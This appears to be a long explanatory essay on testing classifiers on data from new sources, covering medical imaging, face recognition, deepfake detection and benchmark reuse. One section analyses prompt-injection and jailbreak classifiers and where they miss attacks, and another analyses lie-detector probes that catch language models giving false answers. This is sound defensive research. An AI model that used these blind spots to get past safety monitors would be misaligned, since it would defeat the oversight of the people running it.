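Ong Ly and colleagues used 13 datasets, covering 207,487 patients, that went beyond X-rays to include CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. On average, AUC was 0.87 on held-out patients from the training source and 0.68 on a matching dataset from another source.

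The paper describes this as an overestimate of up to 20% on average, where 20% means 0.20 of AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers beat chance by 0.37 on data from their original source and by 0.18 on data from another source, losing about half their advantage.

| Task | Internal AUC | External AUC | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray findings, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
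| X-ray findings, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Lung scarring on CT scans | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Heart conditions on ECGs | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Abnormal lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The CT result is striking because the outside scans came from the same group of hospitals, although another department had made them to plan radiotherapy for lung cancer, with different scanners and settings. The lung-sound result is much weaker evidence. The training source had only 35 normal recordings, so holding out a fifth for the internal test would give it only seven. The 95% interval for the external AUC is also wide, from 0.38 to 0.81.

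Combining training sources did not help much. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR alone and on CheXpert alone both scored 0.76 on the NIH collection, and a network trained on both scored 0.77. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to identify which hospital an image came from and then apply that hospital's shortcuts. But two hospitals are only slightly more varied than one, and this result doesn't rule out that training on data from twenty would work.

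The last column of the table is their proposal for hospitals that have no outside data. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each training image, or the letters and words within each document, and train a new network on the result. Shuffling destroys every shape and every sentence, but it preserves the overall mix of light and dark pixels. If the new network still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using that mix, which Ong Ly and colleagues assume is a mark of the scanner or the ward and will not carry over to another hospital. They then subtract its advantage over guessing:

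> estimated external AUC = internal AUC − (AUC on shuffled data − 0.5)

For the CT scans, the network trained on shuffled data had an AUC of 0.85, so the estimate is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The measured value was 0.66.

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the estimate comes within 4% of the measured score on average, but positive and negative errors partly cancel in that average. Ignoring the signs, the average error over their 11 pairs of datasets is nearly 5 points, so the cancellation makes the method look only slightly more accurate than it is. A more serious concern is that guessing 0.70 for every outside dataset would have done almost as well, with an average error of less than 6 points. But nobody could have known beforehand that 0.70 was the right number to guess, and subtracting the average fall from each internal score would have given an average error of about 10 points.

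The method did badly on the ECGs, where its estimate was 18 points too low. Shuffling an ECG keeps its voltages, and one of the two conditions in that test, thickened heart muscle, often raises the voltage. Some of what the method counted as bias was therefore probably a sign of disease. For networks trained on CheXpert, the uncorrected internal score was closer to the external result than the corrected score was. The method's estimate can also be too high, because it cannot detect a shortcut that depends on shape, such as a word printed in the corner of an X-ray, unless the shortcut also changes the mix of pixel values. A low estimate is a useful warning, but it can't replace a test at another hospital.

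### Classifiers that flag malicious prompts

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents use classifiers to screen the text sent to the language model. The classifiers are meant to detect harmful requests, attempts to bypass the model's safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or web pages that an agent will read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied how such classifiers perform on unfamiliar datasets.

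Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the model's activations (its internal numbers) at the end of the prompt, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the prompt was malicious. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets used in training and 0.912 in a leave-one-source-out test, where the test prompts came from a source excluded from training. The chance that a random malicious prompt ranked below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

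Three other language models gave similar or larger gaps between cross-validation and leave-one-source-out.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gaps are as Fomin reports them, although the two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5. In cross-validation, all four classifiers scored within 0.003 of one another. When one dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools was left out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

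The makeup of the datasets makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. For those 11, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy from the same activations. In real use, attackers and ordinary users may send prompts through the same channel, so datasets with both kinds of prompt are a better guide to real-world accuracy. Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy.

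| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Accuracy falls a lot on two of the four mixed datasets and a little on the other two. Fomin puts the average gap on mixed datasets at 12.5 points, after excluding one that is 95% malicious. The problem therefore affects mixed datasets as well as single-class ones, though with so few datasets, adding one more could easily change the average.

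Some of the fall in AUC to 0.912 may come from differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. A dataset with one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, and each dataset's scores came from a different classifier. Suppose one classifier gives benign prompts scores of 0.1 to 0.3 and malicious ones 0.4 to 0.6, while another gives 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9. Each separates its own dataset perfectly, but in the pool many of the second classifier's benign prompts rank above the first's malicious ones. Such differences would still matter to a company that has to set one threshold in advance, but they are easier to fix than a failure to recognise attacks.

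Other features of the test make it too lenient. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so leaving out a dataset did not always remove its contents from training. Different datasets can also contain the same kind of attack. When Fomin left out both collections of directly harmful requests instead of just one, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the gap. Removing the 14 most suspicious features from one version of the classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, produced changes in accuracy on left-out datasets ranging from −1.75 to +0.7 points.

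Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor that may benefit if customers distrust the usual tests of such classifiers. The paper appeared at a workshop, and its main evidence concerns classifiers that Fomin trained, not competitors' products. The code is public, so other researchers can check the central comparison.

### Eight lie detectors on new data

Researchers have also built classifiers, called probes, meant to detect from a language model's activations when it is saying something false that it would normally get right. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 new responses from three models. Half the responses were true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. The other half were false answers to the same questions, given while the model played a character such as a medieval physician or a believer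 in a flat Earth.

With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both kinds of answer after the same instructions. Two probes hardly changed, at 0.89 and 0.90. Three fell below 0.5, and one of these went from 0.90 to 0.33, so it now usually ranked a false answer as more truthful than a true one.

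The models, questions and answers were the same in both tests, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.33 comes from removing a single regularity in the test set's construction. A test set from a new source can have its own shortcut, in which case a good external score is no more reliable than an internal one. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe, which scored 0.98 in both tests. They had designed its training data to address the weaknesses they found in the other probes, so it still needs a test on data that wasn't used in its design.

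### Fixed thresholds and rarer positives

Users need a yes-or-no answer, and the threshold that produces it is usually chosen on data from the training source. Rafferty and Rajan chose each network's threshold on its own collection and used the same threshold on the others. A DenseNet161 network trained on CheXpert had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 72% on that collection. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity rose to 93%, but its specificity fell to 24%, so it flagged about three quarters of the images without the condition. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review of medical AI, cites an earlier chest X-ray classifier whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 57% to 100% across five datasets.

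Suppose instead that sensitivity and specificity both stay at 95% wherever the classifier goes. Its results can still become much less trustworthy if positives are rarer in the target than in the test set. If π is the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, then the share of flagged cases that really are positive is

> sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The numerator counts the positives that the classifier catches, and the second term of the denominator counts its false alarms. For 100,000 cases:

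| Prevalence | Positives caught | False alarms | Flagged cases that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The classifier's accuracy is 95% in every row. Its AUC would also stay the same, because AUC measures how often a positive case scores higher than a negative one, regardless of how common each is. Many test sets have roughly equal numbers of both classes, so if 95% of positive results were correct in the test, only one in six may be correct in a clinic where 1% of people have the disease.

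To get back to 95% precision at a prevalence of 1%, the classifier could raise at most 50 false alarms among 99,000 negatives, a specificity of 99.95%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that specificity takes about 6,000 negative test cases without one false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to Fomin's classifier, which caught 71% of attempts to talk a model out of its rules and flagged 6.8% of benign prompts in the leave-one-source-out test. If one prompt in a thousand were such an attempt, only about 1% of the flagged prompts would be real attempts. A shift in prevalence is at least easy to correct for if sensitivity and specificity hold steady, because anyone who knows roughly how common positives are in the target can put that figure into the formula without collecting new test data.

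### More sources or more examples?

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between labelling more examples from the sources at hand and finding new sources. Suppose the classifier's accuracy varies from source to source around an average, with a standard deviation of t. If the tester draws K sources at random and labels n examples from each, the score on any one source differs from the overall average for two reasons. The source itself may be easier or harder than most, which contributes a variance of t². The n examples are also only a sample of that source, which contributes s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score, or p(1 − p) for an accuracy of p. The two are independent, so they add up, and averaging over K sources divides the total by K:

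> variance of the average = t²/K + s²/(Kn)

More examples per source shrink only the second term. At 90% accuracy, s² is 0.09. If t is 5 percentage points, t² is 0.0025, and the formula gives the following standard errors.

| Sources | Examples from each | Total examples | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
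| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Testing on 100 examples from each of ten sources gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 5 points for 10,000 examples from one source, and requires a tenth of the labelling. The 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 36 independent examples. A margin of error of two points at 95% confidence would require at least 24 sources, however many examples came from each.

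New sources usually cost more than new examples, since each hospital means another contract and another ethics review. If adding a source costs as much as labelling c examples, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from taking

> n = (s/t) × √c

examples from each source and spending the rest on more sources. Here s/t is 0.3/0.05, or 6. If a new hospital costs as much as 400 labels, the tester should label about 120 examples in each.

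These standard errors apply to the average over all sources. The classifier's accuracy at a hospital that is thinking of buying it will typically differ from that average by about 5 points in either direction. Even with ten sources of 100 examples each, the forecast for one new hospital has a standard error of √(5² + 1.8²), or 5.3 points, and a 95% margin of more than ten points. Testing more hospitals barely reduces this error, and a hospital can find out more by testing the classifier on a few hundred of its own labelled cases.

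In practice, the tester has to estimate t from the scores themselves, by taking their variance between sources and subtracting the average of s²/n. Fomin's results show how large it can be. Accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, almost none of which is sampling error. The average of 80.6% therefore has a standard error of about 4 points. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC, which is so narrow because it treats the 105,000 prompts as independent and ignores the variation between datasets. (The estimate of 4 points is itself rough, since some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only ordinary text, and the 17 classifiers shared most of their training data.)

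The formula assumes that the sources in the test are a fair sample of the ones the classifier will meet later. If they resemble each other more than they resemble future sources, t and the standard error will both be too small. Two hospitals that belong to one company and use the same scanners count for less than two sources. Malicious prompts are especially difficult because the people who write them can change their methods in response to the classifier, and Fomin warns that a leave-one-source-out test does not measure resistance to such changes. In medical imaging, Musa and colleagues found that research relies heavily on large public datasets from a few regions, with little data from poorer countries. Adding ten more teaching hospitals in rich countries would lower the calculated standard error, but the estimate would still apply only to hospitals of that kind.

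## What do constrained and unconstrained test conditions each show?

To find out whether poor light harms face recognition, a tester can photograph people under a bright lamp and then again, in the same pose, under a dim one. Nothing else changes, so any fall in accuracy comes from the light. Holiday snapshots are closer to what a photo app has to handle, but in snapshots poor light often comes with blur, odd angles and half-hidden faces.

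Suppose a classifier recognises 93% of people in sharp snapshots and 65% in blurred ones, and light makes no difference. If 10% of daytime snapshots and 80% of night-time ones are blurred, accuracy is 90% by day and 71% by night. A tester who sorted the snapshots only by time of day would blame darkness for a drop caused entirely by blur. Comparing only sharp snapshots would avoid this mistake, but it requires a record of which snapshots are blurred and uses only a fifth of the night-time ones.

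Constrained tests can mislead too, because the effect of one factor may depend on others that the tester holds fixed. For example, a person whose head is turned might be easy to recognise among ten people but hard to recognise among a million.

### From posed portraits to news photographs

Early face recognition researchers worked with constrained photographs because they had few others. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) reports that these researchers had to hire models and photographers and arrange the lighting themselves. Between 1993 and 1996, the US government paid for a larger collection, FERET, which grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The photographers used the same set-up in all 15 sessions. When companies tried to sell systems built with that period's methods, a change of light or pose, a scarf or glasses could prevent a match.

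Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, used news photographs. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people (Gonzalez-Sosa, Fierrez and colleagues, 2018, *Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild*). In the standard test, a system must classify each pair of photographs as showing the same person or different people. There are 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so guessing would be right half the time.

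Scores rose quickly. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Taigman and Wolf, 2011) reported 91.3%, up from 72% for the first non-trivial result. Facebook's DeepFace reached 97.35% in 2014. A year later, *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) listed 11 methods above 99%, with the best at 99.77%, or about 14 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Five pairs had wrong labels, so the benchmark had almost no room left to rank better systems.

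### Which faces were in the wild?

Nobody controlled the pose, light or expression in LFW's photographs, but the collectors included only faces that Viola-Jones, an early face detector, found in pictures from Yahoo News. The faces it missed were probably harder than average to recognise.

Public figures also appear in the news more often than other people. A matching pair needs two photographs of the same person, and 4,069 of the 5,749 people have only one, so all the matching pairs come from the other 1,680. Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues labelled the dataset by hand and found that 78% of the people were men and 81.5% were white. Babies and children made up less than 1% each.

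The non-matching pairs were often easy to tell apart. If two people are picked at random from a group that is 78% male, they differ in sex 34% of the time, and a system can reject those pairs without comparing facial features closely. Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues compared photographs using only hand-made labels for age, ethnicity, sex, moustache and glasses. The error rate was 11.8% at the threshold where both kinds of mistake were equally common, compared with 28% for the first algorithm. One person made all the labels and may have recognised some of the celebrities, which would have made the labels for matching pairs agree more often. Even so, a high score on LFW is weak evidence that a system can tell apart two men of the same age and ethnicity.

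### What can 3,000 non-matching pairs prove?

The false-match rate is the share of non-matching pairs that a system wrongly accepts. By the rule of three, a system with no false matches on LFW's 3,000 non-matching pairs could still have a rate of 0.1%. That may be good enough for checking one traveller against one passport. A police search compares one photograph with every face in a gallery, so the errors add up. If f is the false-match rate, N is the number of strangers in the gallery and the comparisons are independent, then

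> expected false matches = fN
>
> chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Strangers in the gallery | Expected false matches at a rate of 0.1% | Rate that keeps the chance of any false match at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 12,000,000 | 12,000 | 1 in 114 million |

A tester would need about 28 million independent pairs without one false match to show that a system meets the requirement for a million strangers. LFW could have supplied more than 3,000 pairs, since its 13,233 photographs form 87.5 million possible pairs, nearly all of different people. But each photograph would appear in 13,232 of them, and one person with a common sort of face could cause many false matches, so the effective sample size would be far below 87.5 million.

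### Adding a million strangers

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues built MegaFace to test face searches in large galleries. They collected about a million Flickr photographs of more than 690,000 people as distractors, meaning strangers in the gallery. A system received a photograph of a known person and had to find another photograph of that person among the distractors. The photographs were unconstrained, but the researchers kept the known people the same while raising the number of distractors from ten to a million, so any fall in accuracy had to come from the size of the gallery.

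The leading systems found the right celebrity among ten distractors more than 95% of the time. The table gives their success rates among a million distractors, for celebrities and for people photographed at widely different ages.

| System | Celebrities | People at different ages |
|---|---|---|
| FaceN, large version | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| FaceNet (Google) | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| FaceAll | 64.8% | 25.0% |
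| BareBonesFR | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| FaceN, small version | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The celebrity test used only 80 people, so the three-point gap between the top two systems is not reliable. The differences between the columns are much larger. BareBonesFR and the small version of FaceN scored almost the same on celebrities, but FaceN did more than twice as well across ages.

Nobody could have calculated these results from the small test. A system that succeeds 95% of the time among ten distractors loses to each of them about 0.5% of the time. If that chance were the same for every photograph, the system would almost never succeed among a million distractors. Systems actually succeeded 34% to 73% of the time, so most of the risk lies in a minority of difficult photographs. A test with ten distractors gives little information about how large that minority is.

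The effect of pose also depended on the size of the gallery. With 1,000 distractors, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues found high accuracy for nearly every combination of head positions. With a million, accuracy was much lower when the two photographs showed the head at different angles. A constrained test of pose on a small gallery would have shown little effect of pose.

The faces in MegaFace were also selected. The collectors took faces larger than 50 by 50 pixels, ran a stricter detector over them and removed blurry ones.

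### Mugshots, visas and border cameras

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Its data come largely from government files, and it reports results separately for each type of image. Some tests compare two mugshots, while others compare a visa photograph with a picture taken at the border, or two border pictures. ROC (2025), an American vendor, describes error rates for both kinds of border test at a false-match rate of one in a million, a thousand times lower than the lowest rate LFW could establish.

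Constrained photographs are easier to search. In 2010, NIST reported about 90% recognition among 1.6 million people in visa photographs, mugshots and similar pictures. Five years later, the best celebrity result on MegaFace was 73% with a smaller gallery. The 2010 systems were older and probably weaker, so their higher score points to the photographs. (The people searched for were different too, so the 17 points don't measure the effect of the photographs alone.)

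Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that, by February 2023, Idemia's system was 99.88% accurate on a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Other companies led on profile mugshots, webcam pictures and border photographs. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search, again including a gallery of 12 million, and that its errors in visa and border searches had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. A relative fall is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a drop from 10% to 6% and a drop from 0.1% to 0.06% are both falls of 40%. The figures also come from a vendor, which can choose the results it advertises.

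A system's rank can vary with the type of image. Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories* describes an algorithm that was among the top 40 of 560 on border photographs in February 2024 but 77th at matching visa photographs to border ones. Ranks exaggerate small differences when many systems have nearly the same error rate, but a border agency would still need the result for the kind of photograph it uses.

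Even in NIST's frontal mugshot tests, a few wrong images reversed a comparison between two test conditions. NIST (2021) removed pictures that did not belong in the tests, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. The rate of missed matches fell for every algorithm, and it fell more when the gallery held only recent photographs than when it held each person's photographs from over the years. Searching recent photographs had looked less accurate than searching the fuller records before the correction, but it looked more accurate afterwards.

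Raji and Fried contrast the 0.2% failure rate NIST announced in 2018 with eight police trials in London, in which 96% of identifications were false. The trials used unconstrained images of passers-by, but the percentages also differ because NIST's is the share of searches that fail to find the right person, while London's is the share of alerts that are wrong. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted. If the system finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, it raises about 200 false alerts, and 96% of all its alerts are wrong. The London result is therefore compatible with a low error rate per person, and we can't tell from it how much accuracy was lost to the street conditions.

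### Household objects at odd angles

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, combines ordinary surroundings with deliberate variation. Paid workers photographed household objects with a phone app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and its licence forbids training on it. Barbu and colleagues found that classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet in 113 categories shared by both.

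ObjectNet deliberately varies background and rotation, which weakens the shortcuts found in an ordinary collection, such as an association between chairs and dining rooms. Weaker shortcuts don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in other ways. Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that ObjectNet's scenes are more cluttered. An ImageNet picture often shows a single object close up, while an ObjectNet picture may show a chair, a table and a lamp when only one of them is accepted as the correct answer.

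In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than with the same networks on whole pictures; for bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. His scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, possibly because they averaged over altered copies of each picture and he did not. Compared with their published scores, the gain from cropping was only 10 to 15 points. He estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to their best results.

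The crops help a classifier somewhat, because a person has already selected the object to classify. A fair comparison would also crop the ImageNet pictures. Background, rotation and viewpoint don't fully explain the remaining gap, since Borji found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise.

Object detectors look for every object in a scene, so clutter should affect them less. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The better detector's average precision fell from 51.2% on COCO to 23.9% on ObjectNet pictures. But Borji had labelled only one object in each picture, so a detector could lose points for correctly finding a second, unlabelled chair. Some of the fall may therefore come from the missing labels.

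The networks in these studies date from 2012 to about 2020, so the size of the drop is not a measure of current systems.

### Deepfakes from social media

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that somebody has made or altered with AI. Researchers long tested detectors on fakes that they had generated themselves. For Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the researchers gathered material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, and tested three open-source detectors for each medium. These are the average AUCs:

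| Medium | On each detector's original test data | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Chandra and colleagues put the fall in AUC at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but their results for individual detectors imply a fall of about 41% for video. A detector whose AUC falls from 1 to 0.5 is no better than chance at telling real from fake.

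Retraining the detectors on 60% of the new material raised their average AUC on the rest to 0.90 for audio and 0.70 for video, but only to 0.62 for images. The best commercial image detector was 82% accurate.

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that a better-trained version of one simple method labelled 81% of the test images correctly, compared with the 63% it cites for the original attempt. The researchers credit their choice of training settings, such as how fast the network learns. But they also retrained every part of a large existing network, because training only a final layer had worked less well, so the gain did not come only from tuning the same detector.

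The 81% accuracy was measured on 789 images, so its margin of error is nearly three points either way. Labelling every image fake would have scored 61%. The training images came from the same collection, so the 81% is also an internal result. The commercial companies had not seen the test data, which makes their best system's 82% more impressive. Castaneda and colleagues did show that the earlier failure of open-source detectors was not due to a limit on what such detectors could learn from these images.

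Yu, Zhang and colleagues built a harder test for images, *WildAIGC-Bench* (October 2026). They followed news events and online claims to find 600 AI-generated or edited pictures, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems and ranked them by balanced accuracy.

| System | Fakes detected | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
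| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |

The first two are general-purpose AI models that can read images. UniGenDet was the best specialist model of that kind, and B-Free was the best of ten conventional image detectors. PE-518, another conventional detector, had averaged 95.0% on eight earlier benchmarks. A poor threshold can't explain all the losses, because every conventional detector's AUC was also lower than its average on those benchmarks.

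The general-purpose models may have had an advantage on these pictures that they would not have on a new fake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been exposed to some of the pictures before, and recent web pages used for training could have included the fact-check. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived.

### New generators, compression or harder cases?

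A drop in a detector's performance on any of these deepfake sets has at least three possible causes. The fakes may come from newer generators than those the detector was trained on. Social media sites may have shrunk and compressed the files, destroying the traces the detector relies on. The collectors may also have gathered unusually difficult cases.

The collection methods almost guarantee difficult cases. People often sent files to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't judge them by eye. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and on genuine images, including some that had been wrongly called fake. The best AUC among academic and government detectors was about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Most of the images were low-resolution, and many tools could have made the fakes, so the result combines the effects of difficult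 cases, low resolution and the range of possible tools.

In another respect, the sets are too easy. Chandra and colleagues dropped every file their labellers could not decide on, and Yu and colleagues required documentary evidence that a picture was fake. A fake that nobody has exposed cannot appear in either set. It is unclear whether these exclusions make the sets easier by more than the deliberate focus on suspicious material makes them harder.

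Comparisons within a collection can isolate some causes. Before retraining, two of the video detectors tested by Chandra and colleagues were 21.3 points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. After retraining on material that included such videos, the gap was 5.4 points. Unfamiliar generators therefore probably explain part of the failure on video. Background music, which is unrelated to the generator used for the voice, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18 points.

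Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes twice, once as posted and once cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the share of fakes detected by 5 points on average for conventional detectors and lowered it by 13 points for general-purpose models. The general-purpose models' detection rate fell by 45 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the claim. It rose by 1 point on 35 posts where cropping removed neither. The general-purpose models therefore relied partly on the picture's surroundings, which helps when someone is checking an intact post, but a forger can crop out a watermark.

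The test also included 20 edited photographs with their originals. In 17 of these pairs, most systems classified both versions as genuine. The two versions differ only in the edit, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain why the systems missed it.

A tester could separate the three causes with a balanced set of 800 fakes. Half would come from old generators and half from new ones. Within each half, half the files would be compressed, and half of each resulting group would be pictures that people find hard to judge, giving eight groups of 100. Every picture contributes to every comparison, so the tester can measure the effect of compression, for example, by comparing 400 compressed files with 400 uncompressed ones. If the detector catches about half the fakes, the margin of error on each effect is about 7 percentage points either way.

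Testing whether compression hurts detection more for fakes from new generators takes more data, because the tester has to compare two differences, each based on two groups of 200. This doubles the margin of error to about 14 points, and getting it back to 7 would take 3,200 fakes. The tester should also compress the same proportion of genuine photographs, or compression would become a shortcut for telling real from fake, as it was in GenImage. Fakes from social media can't fill all eight groups, because many are already compressed and nobody knows which generator made them.

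### Clear cases and healthy controls

In medicine, a test is constrained if researchers compare patients who have advanced disease with healthy volunteers. In a clinic, doctors need help with early disease and with people who have similar symptoms from another cause. Testing only the ends of the spectrum from healthy to severely ill causes an error called spectrum bias.

Suppose a classifier's output averages 0 for healthy people, 1 for people with a similar but different illness, 1.5 for early disease and 3 for advanced disease. In each group, the outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC for separating any two groups is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between their averages and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x.

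| Diseased group | Compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | Healthy people | 0.98 |
| Advanced disease | Similar illness | 0.92 |
| Early disease | Healthy people | 0.86 |
| Early disease | Similar illness | 0.64 |

A study of clear cases and healthy volunteers would report an AUC of 0.98. In a clinic where half the diseased patients are at an early stage and half the people without the disease have the similar illness, the AUC is 0.85, the average of the four rows. It is 0.64 for telling early disease from the similar illness, where a doctor most needs help. All three figures could come from the same classifier, scanner and hospital.

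Sensitivity and specificity change as well. With a threshold of 1.5, both are 93% in the study of clear cases, but in the clinic sensitivity is 72% and specificity 81%. Correcting for prevalence alone would not account for this, because the kinds of patient within each class have changed as well as the class sizes. LFW's random pairs had the same weakness, since two strangers of different sex and age are an easy negative case, just as a healthy control is.

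Researchers can avoid the bias by testing everyone whom doctors would refer for the test, in the order they arrive. If they have to recruit the groups separately, they can at least include early and confusing cases and report each group's results. The classifier above detects 50% of early disease and 93% of advanced disease. A screening clinic where 80% of the diseased patients are at an early stage could use these figures to estimate that the classifier would detect about 59% of its diseased patients, provided that its early cases are like those in the study.

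## Does a better benchmark score mean better results on new data?

A hospital choosing between two classifiers only needs to know which will do better on its own patients, but to decide whether to use either one, it needs to know how accurate they will be. If classifier A scores 95% on a benchmark and 80% in the hospital, while B scores 90% and 74%, both scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The tests on left-out hospitals and datasets showed that scores often change on new data. Rankings change less often, but some conditions can scramble or reverse them.

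### Choosing classifiers by their test scores

A benchmark's ranking can become wrong even if the data source never changes, because researchers use the same test set many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. In a machine-learning competition, contestants submit labels for test cases whose correct labels the organisers keep secret, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. A contestant who knows nothing about the task could submit 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keep those that scored above 50%, and then submit their majority answer for each case.

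With 4,000 secret labels, each list the contestant keeps is right on about 50.6% of the cases. The small excess over 50% gives some information about those particular labels, and the majority vote combines this information from hundreds of lists. The final list would score about 61% on the leaderboard but 50% on new cases.

After k submissions to a test set of n examples, this attack can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The number of submissions matters much less if the contestant fixes them all in advance, because the error then grows only as √((log k)/n). For one classifier tested on 4,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 1,000 such classifiers, a margin of 3.6 points covers all of them at once. The risk of an inflated score therefore comes mostly from using earlier scores to design later submissions, which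 statisticians call adaptive use.

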